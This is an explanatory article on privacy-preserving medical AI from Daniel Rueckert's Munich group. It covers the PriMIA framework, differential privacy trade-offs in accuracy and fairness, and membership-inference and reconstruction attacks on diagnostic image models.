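# Privacy-preserving and trustworthy medical AI from Daniel Rueckert's group in Munich

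## Who does this work, and what can a trained medical model reveal about patients?

Privacy-preserving medical AI is a branch of machine learning that aims to train diagnostic models on patients' records while limiting what anyone can learn about those patients from the training process or the finished model. A diagnostic model is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights on many labelled examples, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "normal", until the model can label new ones. A group in Munich led by the computer scientist Daniel Rueckert has worked on privacy-preserving medical AI since at least 2020.

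### People and institutions

Rueckert (Rückert in German) took a doctorate at Imperial College London in 1997, headed its Department of Computing from 2016 to 2020, and in 2020 became Alexander von Humboldt Professor for AI in medicine at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Rueckert remains a professor at Imperial and is a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), according to MCML's *Research Group Daniel Rückert*. In 2025 Rueckert received the Leibniz Prize, Germany's highest research honour. The citation by the German Research Foundation, DFG's *Prof. Dr. Daniel Rückert*, praises algorithms that reconstruct and analyse CT and MRI images, and others that align scans from different times or machines, but does not mention privacy.

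Much of the privacy research began with Georgios Kaissis, a radiologist who did postdoctoral work with Rueckert at Imperial and then led a TUM group on trustworthy and privacy-preserving AI (Helmholtz Munich, *Porträt Georgios Kaissis*). Kaissis conceived and coordinated PriMIA, a software framework for training and running imaging models across hospitals, presented in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2021). Kaissis has since left for the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Potsdam, which announced the professorship on Presseportal in November 2025. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), with Rueckert and Kaissis as senior authors, audits the risk to individual patients. It lists both MCML and HPI as affiliations, but the PriMIA paper does not list MCML.

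Julia Schnabel approaches trustworthy imaging by correcting motion and other faults in scans. According to Helmholtz Munich's *Prof. Dr. Julia Anne Schnabel*, Schnabel directs the Institute of Machine Learning in Biomedical Imaging at Helmholtz Munich, a research centre, and has been a professor at TUM since 2021, with a part-time chair at King's College London. Schnabel also leads a group at MCML. MCML's *Research Group Julia Schnabel* lists several papers on differential privacy written with Kaissis, the most recent for a 2026 conference.

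### Why hospitals pool data, and why removing names is not enough

A single hospital rarely has enough examples to train a medical AI model well. Most medical AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples, according to Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*. Another of the group's papers, *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, adds that such data often come from one centre, while general image-recognition models are trained on collections that are orders of magnitude larger. A model trained on data from one hospital's scanners and patients may perform badly elsewhere. Pooling data from several hospitals would help with both problems, but medical confidentiality and data protection law restrict it.

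The usual way to protect patients' privacy is de-identification. Anonymisation deletes the name, date of birth and similar entries, while pseudonymisation replaces them with a code and keeps the key somewhere safe. Both are weak protection for head scans, because an MRI of the brain also records the surface of the face. *De‐identification procedures for magnetic resonance images* points out that most MRI viewers can render this surface in 3D. Anyone with a set of photographs can then look for a match. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) cite accuracy of up to 98% for Microsoft's commercial face recognition on nameless brain scans. Microsoft later restricted the service, so they tested free software on scans and photographs of 182 volunteers.

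The 98% figure comes from a fairly easy task, in which the attacker has one photograph and must pick the matching scan from a limited set. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* distinguishes this from the much harder task of starting with one scan and searching the whole world for its owner, but still advises caution about sharing scans with the face intact. Researchers can also remove the face from a scan. A committee of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large imaging study, reviewed 11 methods for doing this and tested four on 183 scans. The method it recommended did not alter the brain in any of them, according to *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4*.

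De-facing prevents people from recognizing a patient's face in a scan, but it doesn't protect a patient whose age, admission dates and rare diagnosis single them out in another database. Kaissis went further in *How Medical AI Can Become Trustworthy* (2024), in TUM's research magazine Faszination Forschung, calling removal of the name "completely meaningless" against the latest techniques. That is too strong, since a missing name still stops a casual reader, but he is right about determined attackers. Removing names protects patients even less once somebody has trained a model on the data, because the model can itself reveal information about them.

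### Two attacks

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to find out whether a given person's data were used to train a model. The attacker already has a record of that person, say a chest X-ray, and can use the model as any customer would. The attacker submits the X-ray and gets back a prediction, for example a 78% chance of pneumonia. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. The attacker therefore uses reference models, which are similar models the attacker has trained or downloaded, to estimate how confident the model would be if the X-ray was in the training data and if it was not. The attacker then chooses whichever case better fits the confidence the model actually gave. Knolle and colleagues stress that one query about the target can be enough, and that the attacker never needs to see the model's weights.

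This attack yields only a yes or no, and how much that matters depends on who was in the training data. If a model learned from the general population, a "yes" may tell the attacker little more than that the person once had an X-ray. A "yes" reveals more when everyone in the training data had the same disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who has a person's blood values and confirms that the person was in the data learns the diagnosis.

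The example also counters an objection from within the group. In 2023 Ziller and colleagues, again including Rueckert and Kaissis, judged membership inference to be "of very low practical relevance", because an attacker who already holds the record gains almost nothing from the attack. This argument holds only if the record already contains the sensitive information. An attacker who holds a routine blood test could still learn from the attack why the patient was in the dataset.

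In a *reconstruction attack*, which the PriMIA paper calls model inversion, the attacker tries to recover training data, such as a scan, from a model or its updates. Ziller and colleagues consider this harder than inferring membership, because membership is a single bit of information while an image can contain several million. They also expect patients to fear reconstruction more.

Updates are an especially rich source of information about patients. An update, or gradient, lists how a training example would change the model's weights, and a short calculation shows how an image can be recovered from it. Suppose the first layer of the model computes z = Wx + b, where x is the image as a list of pixel values, W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. Write gᵢ for the effect that a small change in zᵢ has on the model's error. The gradient for the offset bᵢ is then gᵢ, and the gradient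 for the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢ · xⱼ. Anyone who sees both can divide the second by the first to get pixel xⱼ. Real networks are more complicated and usually average over many images, which blurs the result, but a dishonest coordinator can design the network to make recovery work.

An attacker's success depends on what they know and can do, and the stated assumptions about this are called the *threat model*. A customer who sees only predictions is a much weaker attacker than a coordinator who receives every update.

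### Four techniques

**Federated learning** trains one model across several institutions while each institution keeps its own patient data. A coordinating server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and returns the update. The server averages the updates, sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. However, the server receives every update, with the consequences just described.

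**Secure aggregation** is a cryptographic way to add up the institutions' model updates so that only the total is revealed. Suppose three hospitals use one such method, based on random shares, to add the numbers 5, 2 and 4. The first hospital splits its 5 into 17, −20 and 8, keeps the first share and sends one to each of the others. The second splits its 2 into −3, 9 and −4, and the third splits its 4 into 6, 1 and −3, and they distribute their shares in the same way. Each hospital adds the shares it now holds, which gives 20, −10 and 1, and publishes the result. These results sum to 11, the correct total, and no hospital has seen another's number. Real systems draw the shares from a huge range, so that a single share carries no information. The protection fails if only two hospitals take part, because each can subtract its own update from the total to obtain the other's.

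This technique belongs to a wider family of cryptographic methods called **secure multi-party computation**, which let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. A hospital and a model's owner can run a whole diagnosis this way. The hospital contributes a scan, the owner contributes the weights, and the hospital receives a prediction without either side seeing the other's input. The parties must all stay online and exchange a lot of data. The final prediction is also not encrypted, so a membership inference attack, which needs only predictions, is still possible.

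**Differential privacy (DP)** works on what the model learns. It is a mathematical limit on how much the inclusion of one record or one patient can change what a training procedure produces. Formally, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outcomes. Here M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Training must involve chance, so Pr is the probability that the model falls into the set S, and e is the constant 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*: the smaller it is, the closer the two probabilities must lie and the stronger the protection. The small term δ (delta) allows for rare outcomes in which the bound fails; Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the size of the dataset.

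The formula limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a record was in the data. The left side is then the rate at which the attacker correctly identifies members, and the probability on the right is the rate at which the attacker mistakes outsiders for members. Ignoring δ, if ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 1% of outsiders for members can identify at most 2.7% of members. If ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at the same error rate the formula no longer rules out identifying every member.

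To meet the bound, the training software computes how much each record would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise in proportion to that size. Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Rueckert told Faszination Forschung that the method can guarantee "that it will never be possible to re-identify the patient". The bound is weaker than that, and with a large ε it gives very little protection, but no later computation or outside information can loosen it. DP also does not hide general facts. A model may still learn that a certain shadow on the lung suggests pneumonia, since it would have learned this without any one patient's record.

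*Record-level DP* limits the influence of one record, such as one scan, while *patient-level DP* limits the influence of all the records one patient contributed, so that D and D′ differ by a whole patient. A record-level guarantee is weaker for patients with many scans. For a patient with k scans, the general bound allows a budget of k times ε, so five scans at ε = 1 raise the factor from 2.7 to 148. Having many scans is not rare in medicine. The mammography collection EMBED, as Knolle and colleagues used it, holds 360,159 images of 19,429 women, an average of more than 18 each. Ziller and colleagues calculated their guarantees per image and warned that the protection per patient might be significantly lower, since one of their datasets did not show which images belonged to the same person. Multiplying by k can also overstate the risk. In a 2025 workshop paper listed by MCML, Kaiser, Rueckert,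 and Kaissis proposed a way to set the budget per patient directly and reported accuracy comparable to that of record-level DP.

Ziller and colleagues recommend combining the techniques because each protects a different point in the process. Federated learning alone does not protect the finished model, because a membership inference attack on it works the same way wherever the scans were stored.

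| Technique | Raw data in transit | Individual updates | Finished model | Query at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Stops the leak: scans stay in the hospital | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Secure aggregation | No protection by itself | Stops the leak: the server sees only the total | No protection | No protection |
| Secure multi-party computation | Stops the leak if hospitals send only secret shares | Stops the leak when used to add up updates | No protection against attacks on its predictions | Stops the leak: hides the scan and the weights |
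| Differential privacy | No protection | Limits the leak if hospitals add the noise before sending | Limits the leak, to a degree set by ε | No protection for the new scan |

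## How did PriMIA train and run a model without pooling scans?

PriMIA combines all four techniques in one program. Researchers at TUM, Imperial College London and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, built it on OpenMined's PySyft and PyGrid libraries. *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2020) described a first version with federated learning, secure aggregation and encrypted diagnosis. The version in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (2021) added differential privacy.

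Both versions assume *honest-but-curious* participants, who carry out every agreed step correctly but keep whatever they receive and try to work out other people's data from it. Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues (2020) defend this assumption in *AriaNN*, the protocol behind PriMIA's encrypted diagnosis, arguing that hospitals and companies would damage their reputations if caught cheating. The assumption excludes a server that sends the hospitals a doctored network and a hospital that deliberately trains on false labels.

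### A training round

At the start of training, the hospitals need a common average and spread of their data so that they can rescale the scans in the same way. Sharing these figures is harmless for pixel brightness, but PriMIA also accepts other data, such as patients' ages, where even an average could reveal private information. Each hospital therefore adds random noise to its own figures before the software combines them.

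Federated training then begins. In each round, every hospital trains its copy of the model on a few batches of scans (200 scans per batch in the main experiments). If DP is switched on, the hospital also limits each scan's influence on the model and adds noise to mask what remains. Secure aggregation averages the updated models for the next round.

PriMIA weights the average by the number of scans at each hospital. Additive secret sharing, the method of random shares behind secure aggregation, handles this easily. Suppose that, for a single weight in the model, three hospitals with 10, 20 and 10 scans arrive at the values 3, 5 and 4. They multiply value by scans to get 30, 100 and 40. All further sums run on a clock with 1,000 positions, so that 1,030 counts as 30. Each hospital splits its number into three random shares:

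| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 412 | 871 | 747 | 30 |
| Hospital B | 655 | 208 | 237 | 100 |
| Hospital C | 93 | 504 | 443 | 40 |
| Column total | 160 | 583 | 427 | 170 |

Each hospital publishes only its column total. The totals add up to 170, and dividing by the 40 scans gives the new weight, 4.25. Because the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever the hospital's number is, so someone who sees two of its three shares learns nothing about that number.

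Choosing how often the hospitals synchronise means balancing training time against performance. In a small trial with 150 images per node, averaging after every second batch instead of every batch cut training time by about 15% and performance by about 2%, according to the supplement reprinted in Ziller (2024), *Privacy-preserving Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

### Diagnosis on encrypted data

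For an encrypted diagnosis, the hospital splits the scan into two random shares, and the model's owner does the same with the weights. Each side then holds one share of the scan and one share of the weights, and they run the network on these shares.

Additions are easy, since each side just adds the shares it has. Multiplications need help from a third party, the cryptographic provider, which supplies random numbers and never receives any patient data. Say the network must multiply a pixel value of 7 by a weight of 3. Beforehand, the provider picks two random numbers, 5 and 9, computes their product, 45, and gives each side a share of all three. The two sides now reveal only the differences 7 − 5 = 2 and 3 − 9 = −6, which say nothing about the 7 or the 3 to anyone who does not know the provider's numbers. The product they want is

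45 + (2 × 9) + (−6 × 5) + (2 × −6) = 21,

and each side can compute its share of that sum from the shares it already holds.

Comparisons used to be the slow part. At many points a neural network replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two sides must test whether a hidden number is negative without learning the number. AriaNN does this with *function secret sharing*, in which the provider splits up a function instead of a number. Suppose the hidden number is −4. The provider chooses a random mask, say 50, and gives each side a key that contains half of the test "is this at most 50?". The two sides reveal the masked number, 46, and apply their keys to it. Their outputs are shares of the answer "yes", meaning the hidden number was zero or less. Neither side learns the −4, the mask or the answer. Occasionally a masked number exceeds the largest value the system can represent and wraps around,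 which can give the wrong result, but Ryffel and colleagues put this at less than one comparison in a million.

The whole comparison takes one exchange of messages, against 11 in SecureNN, an earlier system. Fewer exchanges save time because the two sides have to wait for the network at each one. In the 2020 tests, PriMIA delivered its encrypted predictions 35% faster than SecureNN when messages took 10 milliseconds to arrive, and 47% faster when they took 100. Encrypted diagnosis still required substantial computing resources, and OpenMined's *Conference Summary* of a talk by Kaissis lists this demand and the limited numerical precision of encrypted computation among the remaining problems.

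Only the hospital combines the final shares and reads the prediction. The scheme depends on the provider staying independent, because if it gave one side its random numbers, that side could unmask the other's data. The hospital also has to trust the model's owner. Ryffel and colleagues point out that an owner could secretly run a biased model or one that needs less computation, and that proving otherwise would take a lot of computation.

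### The pneumonia study

Kaissis and colleagues tested PriMIA by training a model to sort children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with 11.1 million weights, on 5,163 X-rays from a public collection. They tested it on 497 X-rays from two other hospitals, in sets of 145 and 352, and took the correct diagnoses from clinical records. Two radiologists also read the smaller set.

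Besides accuracy, the study reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. It is harder to inflate than accuracy, since a model that gives every child the most common label scores 0. Ziller and colleagues reported these results in 2020, before the group added DP:

| | Accuracy, 145 images | MCC, 145 images | Accuracy, 352 images | MCC, 352 images |
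|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data pooled on one machine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Federated | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Federated with secure aggregation | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Radiologist 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.79 | 0.68 | – | – |

Keeping the data apart therefore lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both federated models were more accurate than both radiologists by a statistically significant margin, which came to about 13 of the 145 X-rays. Nearly all of that gap came from telling bacterial and viral pneumonia apart. The radiologists recognised 96% of the normal X-rays, compared with the models' 88%, but one of them caught only 47% of the bacterial cases and the other only 41% of the viral ones. The radiologists hardly agreed with each other on which kind of pneumonia an X-ray showed,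 so the models' higher scores are a poor guide to who would do better in a clinic, where doctors have more than an X-ray to go on.

With DP at a privacy budget of ε = 6, the federated model reached an MCC of 0.78. This was significantly worse than the models without DP, but not significantly different from the radiologists. Most of what the model learned came from public data. The team first trained it, without privacy protection, on ChestX-ray8, a public collection of roughly 100,000 chest X-rays. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained only that layer on the children's X-rays.

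The federated models reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on new data, while models trained on a single site's share reached only 0.58 to 0.69. This is the most useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to join a federation. The abstract of the 2021 paper is confusing on this point because it describes PriMIA's model as "on par with locally, non-securely trained models", where "locally" means on one machine with all the data pooled.

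According to the PriMIA paper, the three sites were cloud machines, not hospitals. The team randomly divided the public collection into three parts and put them on these machines. Only the test images came from separate institutions. TUM's *New AI technology protects privacy* (2021), however, quotes Ziller as saying that the models "were trained in the various hospitals using the local data", and Physics World's *Diagnostic AI algorithm focuses on privacy protection* repeated this.

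The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 must therefore come mainly from the quantity of data. Physics World attributed it to "larger quantities of more diverse training data", but each site held a random third of one collection, with about 1,720 images instead of 5,163 and the same mixture of scanners, patients and labelling habits as the whole. Even so, a fall of 20 to 30 points is steep for a threefold cut in data, particularly for a kind of network that the group normally started from weights already trained on everyday photographs. Perhaps the training settings suited the federation better than the single sites, in which case the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of federation.

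Differences between real hospitals could change the result in either direction. A model trained at one hospital might do even worse elsewhere, which would strengthen the case for federation. But averaging is also harder when differences in patients and equipment cause the sites to change the model in conflicting ways, and the study's training runs didn't test this. The title's "multi-institutional medical imaging" describes the tests and the software's purpose better than it describes the training.

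The group also tried PriMIA on outlining the liver in CT scans, to show that it was not limited to X-rays. A federated model trained on public data reached a Dice score of 0.94, where 1 means the predicted outline matches the expert's exactly.

Training took roughly three times as long with the privacy techniques as without them. Secure aggregation adds messages between the sites, and PriMIA's version of DP has to process each image in a batch separately, which loses much of the speed that modern hardware gains from processing many at once.

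### Attempts to reconstruct the X-rays

To see whether the protections worked, the team attacked its own models. The attack starts from a model update and adjusts an image until it would produce a matching update. Against a model trained centrally without DP, it produced X-rays that resembled the originals. It recovered nothing usable from federated models with secure aggregation or DP. DP also stopped the attack when the model was trained centrally, with no averaging across sites to help protect the data.

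The 2020 version's results were less clear-cut. The average error of the reconstructed images rose from 2.26 for the pooled model to 2.62 for plain federated learning and 3.22 with secure aggregation. But the errors varied widely from image to image, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.5, so the ranges overlapped heavily. Even when the average error is high, a few patients' scans may be reconstructed accurately.

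For the 2021 paper, the team added a harsher test on MedNIST, a public set of 58,954 small medical images. The attacker intercepted one site's update at the very start of training, when it was computed from a single image, which is about the easiest case for an attacker. The images leaked without protection but not when DP and secure aggregation were used together. However, the noise was so strong that one full pass through the data would have used a privacy budget of only ε = 0.64, and the team did not train the protected model to the end. The result therefore gives little indication of how a finished, useful model would fare.

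These experiments show that one kind of attack failed when the attacker followed the protocol. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), the journal version of a 2023 paper by Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, drops that assumption and considers a dishonest server that chooses the network and the training settings. It reports that such a server could reconstruct nearly all images perfectly in three medical datasets if the hospitals used no DP. When the hospitals trained on realistic batches, 3,328 images at a time in the largest dataset, the share fell below 5%. Even very weak DP stopped the attack. The paper adds that a hospital could detect this kind of server with a simple check, but under PriMIA's honest-but-curious assumption, hospitals had no reason to run one.

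### Limits, and what became of the software

Kaissis and colleagues considered their privacy guarantee of about ε = 6 not rigorous enough for general use, and in their supplement they called the choice arbitrary and biased towards a more useful model. There they also assumed that every patient appears only once in the training data, which makes record-level and patient-level DP equivalent. The assumption would fail in a hospital archive that held two X-rays of the same child. Each site added enough noise to protect its patients by itself, which was more than the combined result needed and probably reduced accuracy.

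PriMIA appears to have remained a research demonstration. Its documentation warns against using it in critical workflows before it has been validated, and still has "xxx" in place of the reference to the published paper. The standard training command runs on simulated sites on a single computer. The code repository, PriMIA (2020), carries a licence that forbids commercial use, which would discourage companies from turning it into a product. A software index, Ecosyste.ms' *pysyft*, shows that developers were still updating PySyft, the library underlying PriMIA, in July 2025, by then as a general tool for analysing data on someone else's server.

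The group soon shifted its focus from collaborative training to DP. In June 2021, a month after PriMIA's publication, it released deepee, a program for training with DP, in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*. Ziller's dissertation lists 20 further papers from the doctoral years, many of them on DP. Only two have collaborative or distributed training in their titles, and both concern its weaknesses: *Adversarial interference and its mitigations in privacy-preserving collaborative machine learning* (2021) and *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (2022).

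In a dissertation three years after PriMIA, Ziller asked why such techniques had not become standard in medicine. Ziller blamed the extra work for programmers and the loss of accuracy, and suggested building the techniques into widely used software or requiring them by law. Ziller also noted that PriMIA's protections make a model worse for any given amount of data, so they are worthwhile only if they lead hospitals and patients to contribute more. As far as Ziller knew, nobody had tested whether they do.

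## What does differential privacy cost in accuracy, and whom does it protect?

Differential privacy (DP) lowers accuracy because it blurs what a model learns from each record. Most medical studies that use DP train their models with a method called DP-SGD. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2025), a review of 74 studies, explains this method step by step.

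### One step of private training

The computer draws a random batch of records and works out a separate gradient gᵢ for each. It then shortens ("clips") any gradient whose length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a fixed limit C:

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

Next it sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σ · C to every entry of the sum. Finally it divides the noisy sum by the batch size and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

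Suppose a model has two weights, and three X-rays produce the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0). Their lengths are 5, 0.5 and 0.6. With C = 1, only the first is too long, and clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), a fifth of its length. The sum is (0.3, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.3), the sum becomes (−0.1, 1.5), and the first weight moves in the wrong direction. Over thousands of steps most such errors cancel out, but some remain and make the model less accurate.

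Software called a privacy accountant tracks how much of the budget training has used. It calculates this from σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given record enters a batch. Researchers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then calculate the σ they need. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) did this for two collections in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*. Each of their 153,502 training X-rays had a 0.08% chance of entering a batch, while the chance was 31% for a collection of 1,625 CT scans. A record that enters batches more often has more chances to affect the model, so small datasets need more noise for the same ε.

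### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks it 50% likely that a patient was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. If δ = 0, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. The attacker's certainty can therefore rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). An attacker who starts with a weaker suspicion ends with a lower ceiling:

| ε | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 1% |
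|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 6, the privacy budget in PriMIA's pneumonia study, the formula rules out almost nothing for the attacker who starts at 50%. But these are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall far short of them.

### The loss of accuracy

Ziller and colleagues measured the cost on three public datasets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 possible labels. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and the model had to pick out the 1,954 that called for immediate treatment. MSD Liver has just 131 CT scans, on which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours. The scores below are percentages, averaged over five training runs:

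| Privacy budget | RadImageNet (MCC) | HAM10000 (MCC) | Liver outline (Dice) | Tumour outline (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 64.95 | 15.60 | 42.84 | 0.96 |
| ε = 8 | 68.75 | 37.48 | 74.71 | 3.01 |
| ε = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | 69.99 | 42.83 | 79.06 | 5.55 |
| ε = 1 billion (RadImageNet: 1 trillion) | 70.83 | 51.98 | 91.20 | 29.73 |
| No DP | 71.83 | 51.66 | 91.58 | 28.38 |

At ε = 8, the model lost about 3 points on RadImageNet and 14 on the skin photographs, and it could hardly find the liver tumours. The tumour outlines were poor even without DP, so the liver result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a clinic would lose by using it.

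Dataset size is only part of the explanation. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 1,625 CT scans from TUM's hospital to detect pancreatic cancer. This dataset is much smaller than HAM10000, but the task was evidently easier. They scored models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures how well a model tells two groups apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. At ε = 8 the AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.993, which was not a statistically significant difference. At ε = 0.29 it dropped to 0.868.

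Pre-training also helps preserve accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained their chest X-ray model on 210,652 X-rays from a US hospital before training it on X-rays from Aachen's university hospital. Its AUC was 0.897 without DP, 0.874 at ε = 7.89 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29. But the privacy budget covers only the Aachen patients, so the American patients get no protection. Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch because they considered it unacceptable to pre-train on non-public medical data that might also leak.

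### Which patients lose accuracy

Clipping weakens the influence of unusual records, so DP might be expected to harm small groups most. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues checked this by comparing how often the model was right about one group and about other patients. The differences for the Aachen X-rays, in percentage points, were:

| Group | No DP | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.34 | +0.66 | +1.40 |
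| Under 30 | +4.00 | +5.53 | +7.05 |
| 70 to 79 | −0.43 | −1.33 | −1.73 |
| 80 and over | −2.67 | −2.89 | −1.63 |

They conclude that DP largely does not amplify discrimination by age or sex, which seems a reasonable conclusion for these X-rays. The under-30s gained the most although they were the smallest age group, probably because younger patients hold still and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their X-rays easier to read. Difficulty also explained the results for individual diagnoses better than rarity did. At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 3.8 points out of 100 for congestion, a hard diagnosis, and by 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. The loss in AUC had almost no correlation with the number of examples of each diagnosis.

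The CT results are more concerning. At ε = 0.29, the model was 9 points more accurate for the youngest quarter of patients than for the rest, and 9.5 points less accurate for the second-oldest quarter. Without DP, no age group differed by more than 2 points. Hospitals therefore most need to check for unfairness when datasets are small and privacy budgets are tight, but most of the studies in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues don't report results by subgroup.

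### Is a very weak guarantee enough?

Since a strict budget can ruin a model trained on little data, Ziller and colleagues asked how far they could loosen it before an attacker could reconstruct scans. They considered three threat models:

- **Worst case.** The attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to what the training reveals. At ε = 8, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.04% on RadImageNet, 1.22% on HAM10000 and 18% on MSD Liver. At ε = 20 the limit for MSD Liver rises to 74%.
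- **Relaxed.** The attacker lacks the image but has an imaginary tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must work out which has happened. The limits at ε = 8 fall to 0.01%, 0.04% and 3.7%.
- **Realistic.** The attacker is the dishonest server described earlier, which knows nothing about the images except their dimensions. No formula covers this case, so the team ran an actual attack.

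At ε = 1 billion, the formulas for the first two attackers allow a success rate of 100%. But the actual attack recovered no image well enough to count as a success, and accuracy on the two smaller datasets was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy without DP. The paper therefore calls it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP.

A rough calculation shows how such a weak guarantee can still stop an attack. The noise setting for HAM10000 at this budget was σ = 0.02. If a photograph with 10,000 pixel values is clipped to a length of 1, a typical pixel value is about 0.01. The noise on each pixel is about 0.02, so an attacker who tries to read the picture pixel by pixel sees mostly noise. But an attacker who already has the photograph can check all 10,000 values for a match at once. The matching signal then adds up to 1 while the noise stays at 0.02, a ratio of 50 to 1, so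 the noise does not stop this attacker from detecting the photograph.

Many attackers fall between the two, because they know what such pictures generally look like. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), from the same group, gave the attacker a diffusion model, a program that has learned from many images how to remove noise from them. They tested it on 5,000 images from each of three collections of everyday objects and faces. Where the signal-to-noise ratio was above about 20, the reconstructions resembled the originals. Between 20 and 5 they kept only broad features, such as a person's apparent gender, and at 5 or below they were unrelated to the original. Even without the original, the attacker can judge well which details to trust by running the program several times and keeping what stays the same.

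By that scale, a well-equipped attacker could reconstruct the skin photographs at ε = 1 billion, where the ratio is about 50, though this is only a rough conversion from one experiment to another. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs was worse at reconstructing chest X-rays, an unfamiliar kind of image, but still produced reasonable results when privacy was weak. Schwethelm and colleagues did not try the more worrying case of using a model trained on X-rays to reconstruct other X-rays.

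In their preprint of December 2023, Ziller and colleagues called their attack sufficient for "all current attack scenarios". Three months later, Schwethelm and colleagues improved on the attack with one extra processing step. Ziller and colleagues left the phrase out of the journal version of July 2024 and warned that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits. They still recommended DP with a very high privacy budget over no DP, which is sound advice if those are the only choices.

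### How one exposed patient disappears in an average

None of this addresses membership inference, against which a budget of a billion guarantees nothing. Knolle and colleagues returned to that attack in 2026 with seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, eye scans, skin photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given patient and 100 had not. They could then measure how well the models' confidence gives away each record:

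AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

Here μ_in and σ_in are the average and spread of confidence on the record for models trained on it, and μ_out and σ_out are the same for models not trained on it. Φ turns the result into the probability that a model trained on the record has higher confidence on it than a model that was not.

The formula uses log-odds, on which 90% confidence is 2.2 and 60% is 0.4. Suppose the averages are 2.2 with a certain X-ray in the training data and 0.4 without it, and the spread is 0.7 in both cases. The fraction is then 1.8 / 0.99, or about 1.8, and the AUC is 0.97. If the averages differ by only 0.02, the AUC is 0.51. A patient's score is that of their most revealing record, on the assumption that the attacker has it.

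Earlier audits usually pooled all records into one score. If an attack has an AUC of 0.505 for 99 patients and 0.99 for one, the average is 0.51, and a hospital that saw only this figure would conclude that attackers can do little better than guess. The standard pooled score is calculated differently but hides the exposed patient in much the same way. In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found pooled scores close to chance and a small number of highly vulnerable patients.

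Larger and more accurate models exposed more people. For the skin photographs, the share with an AUC of 0.95 or more was:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Share of patients at 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

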